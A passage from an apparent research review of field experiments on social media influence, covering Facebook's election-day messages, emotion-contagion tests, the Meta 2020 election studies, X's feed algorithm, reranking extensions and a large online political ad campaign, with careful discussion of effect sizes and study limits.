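Most of the estimated votes came from people whose friends saw the message. Facebook assigned the message at random, so Bond and colleagues could estimate a friend's influence by comparing people whose friend saw it with people whose friend did not. They defined close friends as those who interacted more often than about 80% of all pairs of Facebook friends. Each close friend who got the social message raised a person's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points, while other Facebook friends had no detectable effect. Across all of a person's close friends, the estimated increase was about 1.8 points, or 282,000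 votes nationwide. Some of this influence may have happened face to face, since close friends on Facebook often see each other in person.

The total of about 340,000 votes equals 0.14% of the voting-age population, and about four-fifths of those votes depend on the estimate for close friends. To test that estimate, Bond and colleagues kept the friendships and votes as they were, randomly reshuffled who had received the message, and repeated this many times. In 95% of these simulations, the effect per close friend fell between −0.181 and 0.174 points by chance. The real estimate of 0.224 is only a little above that range, so an influence on friends is likely, but its size is uncertain.

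Facebook repeated the experiment on the day of the 2012 presidential election. This time it tested the banner at the top of the page separately from stories in the feed about friends who had voted. It assigned 96% of users to both, 1% to neither, and the rest to only one. Among 15.1 million users with matched records, turnout was 74.08% in the group assigned to both and 73.91% in the group assigned to neither. The gap of 0.17 points could have been due to chance. When Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimate became 0.24 points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44.

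Adjusting for past voting is a reasonable way to reduce noise, because people who voted last time usually vote again, but a result that is distinguishable from zero only after an adjustment is weaker evidence than one that doesn't need it. A smaller effect than in 2010 is also to be expected, because presidential campaigns already contact many of the people who might stay home, and the 2012 figure includes people who did not log in on election day. Jones and colleagues estimate an effect of about 0.35 points among people who did log in that day.

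| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout | 0.39 points | 0.24 points |
| People with matched records who got the message | about 6.2 million | about 14.5 million |
| Extra voters, direct | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Extra voters, through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |
| Total | 340,000 | 270,000 |

The direct effect per person was smaller in 2012 than in 2010, but it produced more votes because Facebook had grown. The banner also raised turnout among viewers' close friends, by about 0.10 points per friend. The stories in the feed had no detectable effect on friends' turnout. Jones and colleagues used a stricter definition of a close friend than the 2010 study did, which gave each person about five. The two estimates for friends are therefore not directly comparable.

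These are all estimates of extra voters, who can support either side. Facebook showed the message to nearly everyone, so many of the extra votes would have canceled out. A company that wanted to help one party could show such a message only to that party's likely supporters. Neither experiment tested this, but a few hundred votes in a decisive state can be enough to change the result. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, and with it the presidency.

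### Emotional posts and users' own words

Facebook also tested whether emotions spread through the feed by changing which posts people saw. Unlike the election-day message, this experiment didn't ask people to do anything. It ran from January 11 to 18, 2012, and involved 689,003 people (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014).

Facebook identified emotional posts with a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, which compares text with lists of positive and negative words. A post counted as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the corresponding list. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%.

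Facebook hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded their feed, each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. The user could still find the post on their friend's own page, and it might appear the next time they loaded the feed. Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random from two control groups.

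Kramer and colleagues then counted the emotional words in people's own status updates. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their updates fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest change is one word in a thousand. Participants wrote an average of about 180 words each that week, so it amounts to roughly one fewer positive word for every five or six people. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations.

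Kramer and colleagues argue that small effects still matter at Facebook's scale. They calculate that an effect of 0.001 standard deviations in early 2013 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions in status updates per day. The calculation is much the same as for votes, but the total matters less. Unlike extra votes in one place, which can change who wins, slightly different wording in hundreds of thousands of updates does not add up to any single outcome.

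It is also unclear whether anyone's mood changed. Nobody asked the participants how they felt. Kramer and colleagues note that the program's scores correlate with how people say they feel and with physical measures of well-being, but that does not show that a difference of one word in a thousand reflects a change in feeling. The program also counts words from a list without considering context, so "happy" counts as positive even in "I'm not happy".

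People may also have changed their tone without changing their mood. Someone who sees few cheerful posts may feel awkward about sharing good news, or more comfortable complaining. Kramer and colleagues argue that imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because hiding negative posts also led people to use more positive words. But adjusting to the tone of the feed could produce that result too, and the effects of hiding one kind of post on the use of the opposite kind of word were the smallest in the study.

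*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports a later experiment in which people were asked directly about their emotions. Those who left Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who left for only one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations. These self-reports are better evidence about mood, although participants knew they had left and may have expected to feel better. The experiment also tested use of the whole platform, so it does not show that a feed algorithm can steer moods by choosing among posts.

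Facebook did not ask the people in the 2012 experiment for permission, and the researchers treated acceptance of its data use policy as consent. Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection may not have fully met the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out. The 2020 experiments included only people who had agreed to take part, which was fairer to users but made the samples much smaller and less typical.

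### Four experiments during the 2020 election

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, worked with outside academics on studies of the 2020 US presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project, considered the studies rigorous. But Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, quotes his view that Meta's role in setting the agenda made the researchers less independent.

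Three experiments changed volunteers' feeds for three months, a fourth paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram, and a fifth removed political advertisements.

**Chronological feeds.** Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, switched randomly chosen volunteers on both platforms to a chronological feed and left the rest on the normal algorithm. People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. According to Iyer, the share of their Facebook feed from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher than with the algorithm, and the share Facebook classified as uncivil was almost half as large. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what they saw.

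Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in how much more warmly people felt toward their own party than toward the other (affective polarization), how far apart they were on political issues, or whether they reported voting.

The algorithm showed people more content from like-minded sources overall than the chronological feed did. But *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, by solomonmg, points to a result in the study's supplementary material that the algorithm showed them less *political* content from those sources. Turning the algorithm off was therefore not the same as taking people out of a political echo chamber.

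A second experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed everything that friends, groups or pages had reshared from some volunteers' feeds. Facebook advertised the study to 14.6 million users, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) consented to take part. The volunteers were unusually heavy users. Iyer reports that those with the normal feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American who used it at least monthly, and those without reshares spent 64% more, so removing reshares cut their time by about 5%.

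People whose feeds had no reshared posts saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan news stories. They also knew less about recent news, at least within the sample, but their political opinions did not detectably change.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether echo chambers polarize people. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, Facebook lowered the ranking of every post in the treatment group's feeds that came from friends, groups and pages that leaned the same way as the user. The study analyzed 23,377 people. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw (143 of 267 posts on a typical day) and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw (92 of 255).

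The share of content from the other side rose less, from 20.7% to 27.9%, because much of the replacement came from sources that leaned neither way. Facebook had applied the strongest demotion it could without leaving some users' feeds nearly empty. An algorithm can change only so much of what people see when their feed is made up of posts from accounts they chose to follow.

Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight sets of political attitudes, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. This may be partly because political posts made up only 6.9% of the median American user's feed. Users also partly offset the change by reacting to or commenting on a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw.

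In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts. They paid 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election and the rest $25 to stay off for one week, so the experiment measured the effect of about five extra weeks away. During those five weeks, the share of people using the platform on a given day was about 83% lower in the six-week group than in the one-week group.

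Leaving Facebook or Instagram had no significant effect on polarization, on whether people considered the election legitimate, or on turnout, as measured by either the survey or public records. It reduced political participation by 0.167 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.090 for Instagram, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online.

The Facebook group also knew less about the news, by 0.098 standard deviations. For comparison, college graduates scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than others on the same questions. Those who left Facebook were less likely to know, for example, that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They were also less likely to believe three false stories, including one about millions of fraudulent ballots, but they did not get significantly better overall at telling true stories from false ones. Participants'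 attitudes may have changed so little because leaving barely reduced how often they got political information. People who left either platform reported getting it about once a week less often than the others, who averaged 26 times a week, a drop of about 4%.

### What the 2020 studies could have missed

These null results are informative about attitudes because the studies could have detected small effects. Nyhan and colleagues calculate that their study could detect a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations, and they rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight of their main outcomes. Allcott and colleagues rule out effects larger than 0.04 on issue polarization and on the perceived legitimacy of the election.

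The blog post *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* gives standard errors of at least 0.01 standard deviations for the survey questions in the chronological-feed and reshare experiments. By a common rule, a study will detect an effect four times out of five if the effect is 2.8 times the standard error, so the smallest effect these two experiments could reliably detect was about 0.03 standard deviations. The blogger had predicted effects of 0.02 or less, and so expected the studies to miss most of them. The studies did detect a 0.035 reduction in news knowledge from chronological feeds, though Guess and colleagues do not count it as a significant change in political knowledge.

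Allcott and colleagues estimate that five weeks without Facebook lowered affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations, but the result was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing many outcomes. They cite an estimate that this polarization has grown by 0.021 standard deviations per year in the United States since 1978. If the effect was real, five weeks away from Facebook reversed about a year and a half of that growth, which is a lot for five weeks but small compared with the increase over four decades. Whether an effect of this size matters depends on how long it lasts and whether it builds up.

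The studies were much less sensitive to changes in votes. Nyhan and colleagues calculated in advance that with a sample of about 24,500 they could detect a change in vote choice of 1.6 percentage points among likely voters. Allcott and colleagues could rule out only changes in turnout larger than about 1.6 points. The 2010 message raised turnout by a quarter of that, so an experiment the size of the 2020 studies would probably not have detected it.

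Allcott and colleagues estimated that leaving Facebook in 2020 lowered Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in their sample by 1.16 percentage points. That would change the gap between the candidates by about 2.3 points, enough to decide a close race. The result narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The estimate may also be too high, because people's opinions of Trump barely changed. Based on the usual relationship between opinions and votes, the researchers would have expected an effect less than a third as large. If Facebook did help Trump, the feed algorithm was not necessarily the cause, since his campaign may have used the site better or users may have posted more in his favor.

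The experiments put posts in date order, removed reshares, or showed people fewer posts from their own political side, and every participant got the same kind of change whatever their politics. None tested a feed designed to persuade people. Other changes would probably have a larger effect on votes, so the results do not show the limit of Facebook's performative power.

### Disputes about the 2020 results

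The most prominent criticism of the chronological feed experiment came from Bagchi and colleagues in 2024. They pointed out that Meta had emergency ranking measures in force during part of the three-month study, so the control group did not have Facebook's ordinary algorithm the whole time. If those measures reduced misinformation, they caused some of the difference in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, and the ordinary algorithm might have compared less favorably with the chronological feed.

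The researchers replied to this criticism. Random assignment protects the basic comparison, because both groups used Facebook during the same weeks. The study measured the difference between a chronological feed and the algorithm Meta was running at the time. The criticism casts doubt on whether the result applies to an ordinary month.

A more general problem is that each experiment changed the feeds of only a small number of people. As Iyer notes, people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic, which may have affected what those friends posted or shared. If Facebook changed everyone's feed, news outlets and campaigns would also start writing for the new system. Allcott and colleagues similarly warn that removing Facebook altogether could change what the media cover and how people get information.

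The 2010 experiment suggests how much effects that spread between users could matter, since most of its estimated extra votes came through close friends. Almost everyone in the control group had friends who saw the message, so the 0.39-point difference between the groups left out most of the message's total effect. An experiment on a few thousand scattered volunteers would miss the same kind of effect. Such effects could also work against the direct effect, so changing everyone's feed would not necessarily do more than the small experiments suggest.

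The studies could also have missed effects that take longer than three months. Most participants had used Facebook for years, and a different feed might not reverse the effects of those years. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the results depended on how long people had been members, which is some evidence against this explanation. But they agree that only longer experiments or studies of new users could settle the question. They also note that they reduced like-minded content, for ethical reasons, and that increasing it might have had a larger effect. An experiment on X also suggests that the direction of the change may matter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that switching people to an algorithmic feed did change their opinions.

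Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that questions about general attitudes are the wrong way to look for effects that build up slowly. It recommends also asking people about specific experiences, such as the kinds of content they have recently seen. In an earlier study, a month away from Facebook changed people's answers to questions like these but not their attitudes toward others. Such questions could reveal harms that broad attitude scales miss, although a bad experience on a platform doesn't necessarily change how someone votes.

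The platforms have also changed since 2020. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, under pressure from TikTok. The Instagram part of the chronological-feed study was therefore out of date before Guess and colleagues published it.

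## Switching and re-ranking feeds without the platform's help, 2023 to 2026

Platforms rarely cooperate with outside researchers, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes, so some teams have changed people's feeds without the platforms' help. One team paid people to change a setting that turns X's feed algorithm on or off. Switching it on shifted some users' opinions on current political issues by about 5 to 7 percentage points in seven weeks. Two other teams asked volunteers to install browser extensions that reordered their feeds on their own computers. The extensions changed people's feelings toward the opposing political party by about 2 degrees or less on a 100-degree scale.

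### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The "For you" tab used an algorithm that reordered these posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier and colleagues used this choice to test X's algorithm without changing it.

The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% the chronological one. In July 2023 the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before. They paid participants $2.50 to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks and then answer a second survey. About 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time. The results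 are intention-to-treat effects, so they include participants who didn't stay on their assigned feed.

Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with more conservative opinions than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index combining all the questions about policies and current events, they were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative.

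The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The estimated effect on an index of partisanship and affective polarization was −0.004 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval, inferred from the p-value, of roughly −0.04 to 0.03. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party attachments are too rigid to change in a few weeks. The experiment did not measure votes, but people who now prioritize different issues and feel the same about the parties may well vote as they did before.

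Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. This comparison included 3,759 people, about three times as many as the other comparison, so it could have detected a fairly small change. The estimate for the combined index was 0.017 standard deviations, with an implied confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06. If switching the algorithm off had undone the effect of switching it on, the estimate would have been about −0.12.

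The averages for the four groups show the pattern:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican priorities (score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable (%) | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment (%) | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

After seven weeks, the people who had switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along. This would make sense if the algorithm had changed its regular users' opinions before the study and those changes had lasted. But the regular users had chosen their feed themselves or kept the default, so they may have differed from the others from the start.

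### How followed accounts could make the effect last

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. To test this, they asked participants to install an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model then labeled the posts by political leaning and type of account.

The algorithm first changes which accounts people see. Political activists wrote 21.5% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 27.3% in the algorithmic ones, while the share from news organizations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and that of liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts were still more common, probably in part because 46% of the participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans.

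Next, users follow some of the accounts they discover. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Those who switched also followed more activists, and the entire increase was in conservative activists.

These accounts then appear in the chronological feed too, since it shows whatever the user follows. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who had never switched. The groups had shown no such difference before the study.

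People who turn the algorithm off keep following the accounts they found through it. By the end of the study, those who switched to the chronological feed followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who stayed on the algorithmic one. The people who switched saw more news and fewer posts from liberal activists, but the share of conservative content in their feeds did not change significantly.

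This account fits the data, but parts of it rest on small samples. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed. They also did not switch anyone's algorithm on and then off again, so they inferred the persistence from two different groups of users. And because they did not randomly assign people to follow particular accounts, they cannot tell whether the follows sustained people's opinions or whether opinions last once formed.

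Gauthier and colleagues argue that the same process may explain why a chronological feed made no difference to political attitudes on Facebook in 2020, since users could already have followed pages the algorithm suggested. But a Facebook feed also contains posts from friends, whom many users know in person and would follow anyway, so the process may be weaker there.

If a feed can change opinions by changing whom people follow, an experiment that turns it off will underestimate its influence. Users could also be free to leave the algorithm and still be affected by what it recommended earlier.

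### How far to trust the X result

All four experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) praised the study's methods. Their main reservation was that it covered one platform in one country over seven weeks. X also changes its algorithm often, so the effect could differ today.

The political effect comes from the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, a fairly small part of the sample. Of these, 580 switched to the algorithm. The p-values for Republican priorities and the Trump investigations were 0.023 and 0.022, not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The confidence interval for the Trump question runs from 0.8 to 10.2 percentage points, so the effect could be trivial or very large. The researchers did not calculate beforehand how many participants they needed, because their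 budget determined the number.

The combined index is stronger evidence, since it reduces many questions to one test and has a p-value of 0.004. The researchers also preregistered the experiment. The algorithm therefore probably moved opinions in a conservative direction, but the individual percentages are rough.

Selection is a harder problem, because people on the chronological feed had deliberately moved away from X's default. They were slightly older, more likely to have a college degree and more likely to use X for serious news. When the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, the results barely changed, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. Someone who wants control over their feed might react unusually strongly to losing it, or might follow new accounts more readily. Random assignment shows that the algorithm caused the change among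 these users, but not that other users would have responded the same way.

The effect also seems to depend on a person's politics. It came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably, but the pattern suggests the algorithm mostly strengthened views people were already open to.

By a rough calculation, switching on the algorithm for every American adult who uses X's chronological feed would raise the share of all American adults who object to the Trump investigations by about 0.3 percentage points. Belén Laspra, one of the four experts, cites an estimate that 21% of American adults use X. If 24% of those were on the chronological feed, as in the sample, they would make up about 5% of adults. If the algorithm had already had the same effect on X's other users, its total effect would be about 1.2 points.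 Both figures are probably too high, because Gauthier and colleagues studied active users and expect smaller effects on people who rarely log in. But Laspra notes that many journalists and politicians use X, so what happens there can also reach people who don't.

None of this shows that X set out to make its users more conservative. The experiment took place about a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump, and an earlier study found that the algorithm already favored right-wing posts under the previous owners. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes engaging posts, which in this case happened to be more conservative. If so, the opinion shift was a side effect, and a feed designed to persuade could shift opinions more.

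### Demoting and promoting hostile posts

The X experiment could compare only the two feeds that X offered. With a browser extension, researchers can test their own ranking. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method, describes how the extension intercepts the posts that the platform sends to the browser, passes those that need a score to a ranking model, and displays the feed in the new order.

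*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X in the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election. Earlier experiments had changed the order of posts or the mix of sources, but this one targeted posts that the researchers thought likely to make people dislike the other party.

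A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The extension left everyone's feed alone for the first three days of the ten-day study, then changed the treatment groups' feeds for the remaining seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw about 91% fewer of them. It deleted none of them, co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern Global News, so anyone who scrolled far enough would still find them. In a second experiment, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that matched the user's own politics, which raised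 exposure to hostile posts by about 23%.

On the day after the study, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Short surveys inside the feed showed similar changes, and differences of about 5 points out of 100 in how angry people felt at that moment. The effects on emotions had disappeared by the final survey.

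Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these shifts to about three years of the long-term rise in polarization in the United States. They did not measure how long the shifts lasted, because they did not survey participants again later.

The estimates are also imprecise. The confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The researchers had planned for a 95% chance of detecting a true effect of 2 degrees, but an interval this wide implies a chance of only about one in two. When a study can easily miss an effect, statistically significant estimates tend to be too large. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because two separate groups of participants moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted.

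Most participants (74%) said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Time on the site, likes and reposts did not change significantly. A platform could apparently make a change like this without most users noticing and without an obvious commercial cost.

However, the participants were not typical social media users. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and political posts made up an average of 32% of participants' feeds, far more than in the typical American's Facebook feed in 2020. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, adds that the participants all used X in a web browser and were willing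 to install the extension, and that the effect on voting is unknown.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a larger team (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a longer period around the 2024 election, testing five ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit. They chose three through a competition among researchers and added two themselves. The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension installed for at least a week, including 2,729 in a control group that saw the platforms' normal ranking.

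The five rankers worked in different ways:

- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same but also moved insults, threats and expressions of moral outrage down.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict common ideas about Democrats and Republicans, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
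- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum.

Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.003 to 0.05). The polarization index combined feelings toward each party with how comfortable people were having friends from it. On the feeling scale alone, the average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees from about 40, but this change missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

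| Ranker | Polarization (standard deviations) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
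| All five, as reported | −0.027 | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

Of the five rankers, only Add News and the one that also demoted toxic posts reduced polarization significantly on their own. The estimates for the other three were also reductions, but this is weaker support than it may seem, because all five rankers were compared with the same control group. If that group became slightly more polarized by chance, every ranker would look more effective than it was.

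Stray and colleagues report that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They conclude that a platform can make its feed less divisive without losing its users' attention. But these combined figures may not represent all five rankers. They are almost identical to the study's separate estimates for the two bridging rankers, and a simple average of the five results for X is an increase of only 0.13 minutes. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute.

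The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about how much the other side supports it. Even Add News did not make people better informed. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. An index of experiences on the platforms, such as learning something useful or seeing something upsetting, worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts that users did not follow.

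The study had ten main outcomes, so a modest result on one of them could be due to chance. But the fall in polarization is close to earlier findings. In an earlier field experiment, people who subscribed to news outlets from the other political side became less polarized by about 0.03 standard deviations. A review of efforts to reduce polarization found an average change of 5.4 degrees, but most of the efforts were one-time interactions, and the reviewers doubted that the effects would last or that the efforts could reach large numbers of people.

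### Why six months did not do more than ten days

Months of re-ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge produced a smaller change than the ten-day experiment did. If the effects of a feed built up steadily, the longer study should have produced a much larger change.

The two studies' results differ by more than their headline figures do. Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees measures only warmth toward the other party. Stray and colleagues' 1.5 degrees is the change in the difference between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, and about half of it seems to have come from people feeling cooler toward their own. Warmth toward the other party therefore probably rose by only about 0.7 degrees in that study, a third of the effect in Piccardi and colleagues' shorter one. Both estimates are imprecise, so some of this difference could be due to chance.

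Participants had also received less than six months of treatment when they were surveyed. The two bridging rankers started in early September 2024 and the other three in early October, with a further delay on Facebook. The final survey was in mid-January, but the main estimate also uses a survey from the week before the election, when three of the rankers had been running for about a month or less. By January 10, only 5,294 of the 9,386 participants still had the extension, and 3,739 people answered the last survey.

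Phone use probably explains more of the difference. The extension worked only on computers, where participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms combined. On their phones, they saw the normal feed. Piccardi and colleagues told their participants to use X only in the browser, where they spent an average of 44 minutes a day. The shorter experiment therefore replaced most of what people saw on X, while the longer one changed a small part of their social media use.

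Seven days at 44 minutes a day comes to about 5 hours of re-ranked feed, while someone who kept the extension until January and used the platforms for 8.5 minutes a day would have had 14 to 18 hours. If only total exposure mattered, the longer study should have had the larger effect. More plausibly, feelings toward the other party depend on what people have seen recently and how much of it comes from the altered feed.

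The two studies also differed in their participants and rankers. Stray and colleagues did not require participants' feeds to contain a minimum amount of political content, and many had few hostile posts to begin with. Most of their rankers added or promoted constructive posts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts from view. The ranker in the Stray study that came closest to removing hostile posts to that extent was one of the two that reduced polarization significantly.

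Stray and colleagues argue that their result shows the effect of a permanent change, because people in the industry have found that users usually adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. If so, the effect would last as long as the ranking did but would not keep growing. The X experiment suggests a way around this limit, because a feed that leads people to follow new accounts changes what they see later. The extension could not easily reproduce this on phones, where the platform's own algorithm continued to suggest accounts.

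Like the 2020 experiments on Facebook, these experiments changed the feeds of only scattered volunteers, so they could not show how the volunteers' friends and people who post would respond if everyone's feed changed. Stray and colleagues could not test a platform-wide change, but they plausibly expect it to reduce polarization more than their extension did, because it would reach phones and reward people for posting constructively.

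## Political advertising and personality targeting

An advertiser cannot change how a feed works, but it can pay to insert a message and choose roughly who sees it. An information-only AI could write the ads, choose the audience, or both. In the largest experiment on online political advertising, eight months of ads had no detectable effect on average turnout. In a well-known test, matching ads to people's personalities raised purchases by about half, but so few people bought anything that the gain was roughly 5 purchases per 100,000 people reached.

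### Eight months of ads in five states

Most earlier field experiments exposed people to only a small amount of advertising, and many found little or no effect. The pollster Mark Mellman compared these experiments to a health study in which one group eats a single potato chip and the other eats none. Nobody would expect a difference, and the result would reveal little about the effects of eating chips regularly.

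*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a whole campaign instead. Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million on ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in the eight months before the 2020 election. The ads ran on Facebook, Instagram and the Outbrain ad network in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Acronym targeted people who, according to its models, had no strong preference between the candidates and might or might not vote. It withheld the ads from a random set of these voters. The researchers later checked public records for 1,711,547 people in the treatment group and 287,735 in the control group.

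Turnout was 54.6% in both groups. After adjusting for past voting and similar traits, Aggarwal and colleagues estimate that the campaign changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17.

Facebook matched about 60% of the treatment group to accounts, and the average matched person received 754 ad impressions. An impression means only that an ad appeared on someone's screen. People clicked on about 1% of the promoted news stories that made up much of the campaign, and 53% of the videos played for at least two seconds while mostly in view. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* corrects the size of the matched audience to 1,993,216 people, or $4.46 per person, because the original article had accidentally added the word "million" to that number. None of the five corrections in the errata changes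 a conclusion.

The −0.06-point estimate is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people whom Facebook could not match. If the ads had no effect on those people, dividing by 0.6 gives a range of about −0.5 to 0.3 points for the people the ads reached. Even hundreds of impressions therefore did not raise average turnout by more than about a third of a point.

This answers the complaint about small doses, at least for turnout in a presidential race. But voters in these states also heard about the candidates from many other sources. By the corrected figures, Acronym accounted for 0.68% of all Facebook spending on federal races in that period. The experiment measured the effect of adding one more large campaign when people already see a lot of politics, and the same ads might have more effect in a contest that gets little attention. The sample also left out everyone over 55, because Acronym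 had lost its full list of the treatment group and the surviving copy covered only younger people.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the ads were meant to change whom people voted for, but ballots are secret, so Aggarwal and colleagues could only look for signs of persuasion in who turned out. The campaign raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump. The 0.7-point difference has a confidence interval from 0 to 1.4 points (p = 0.036).

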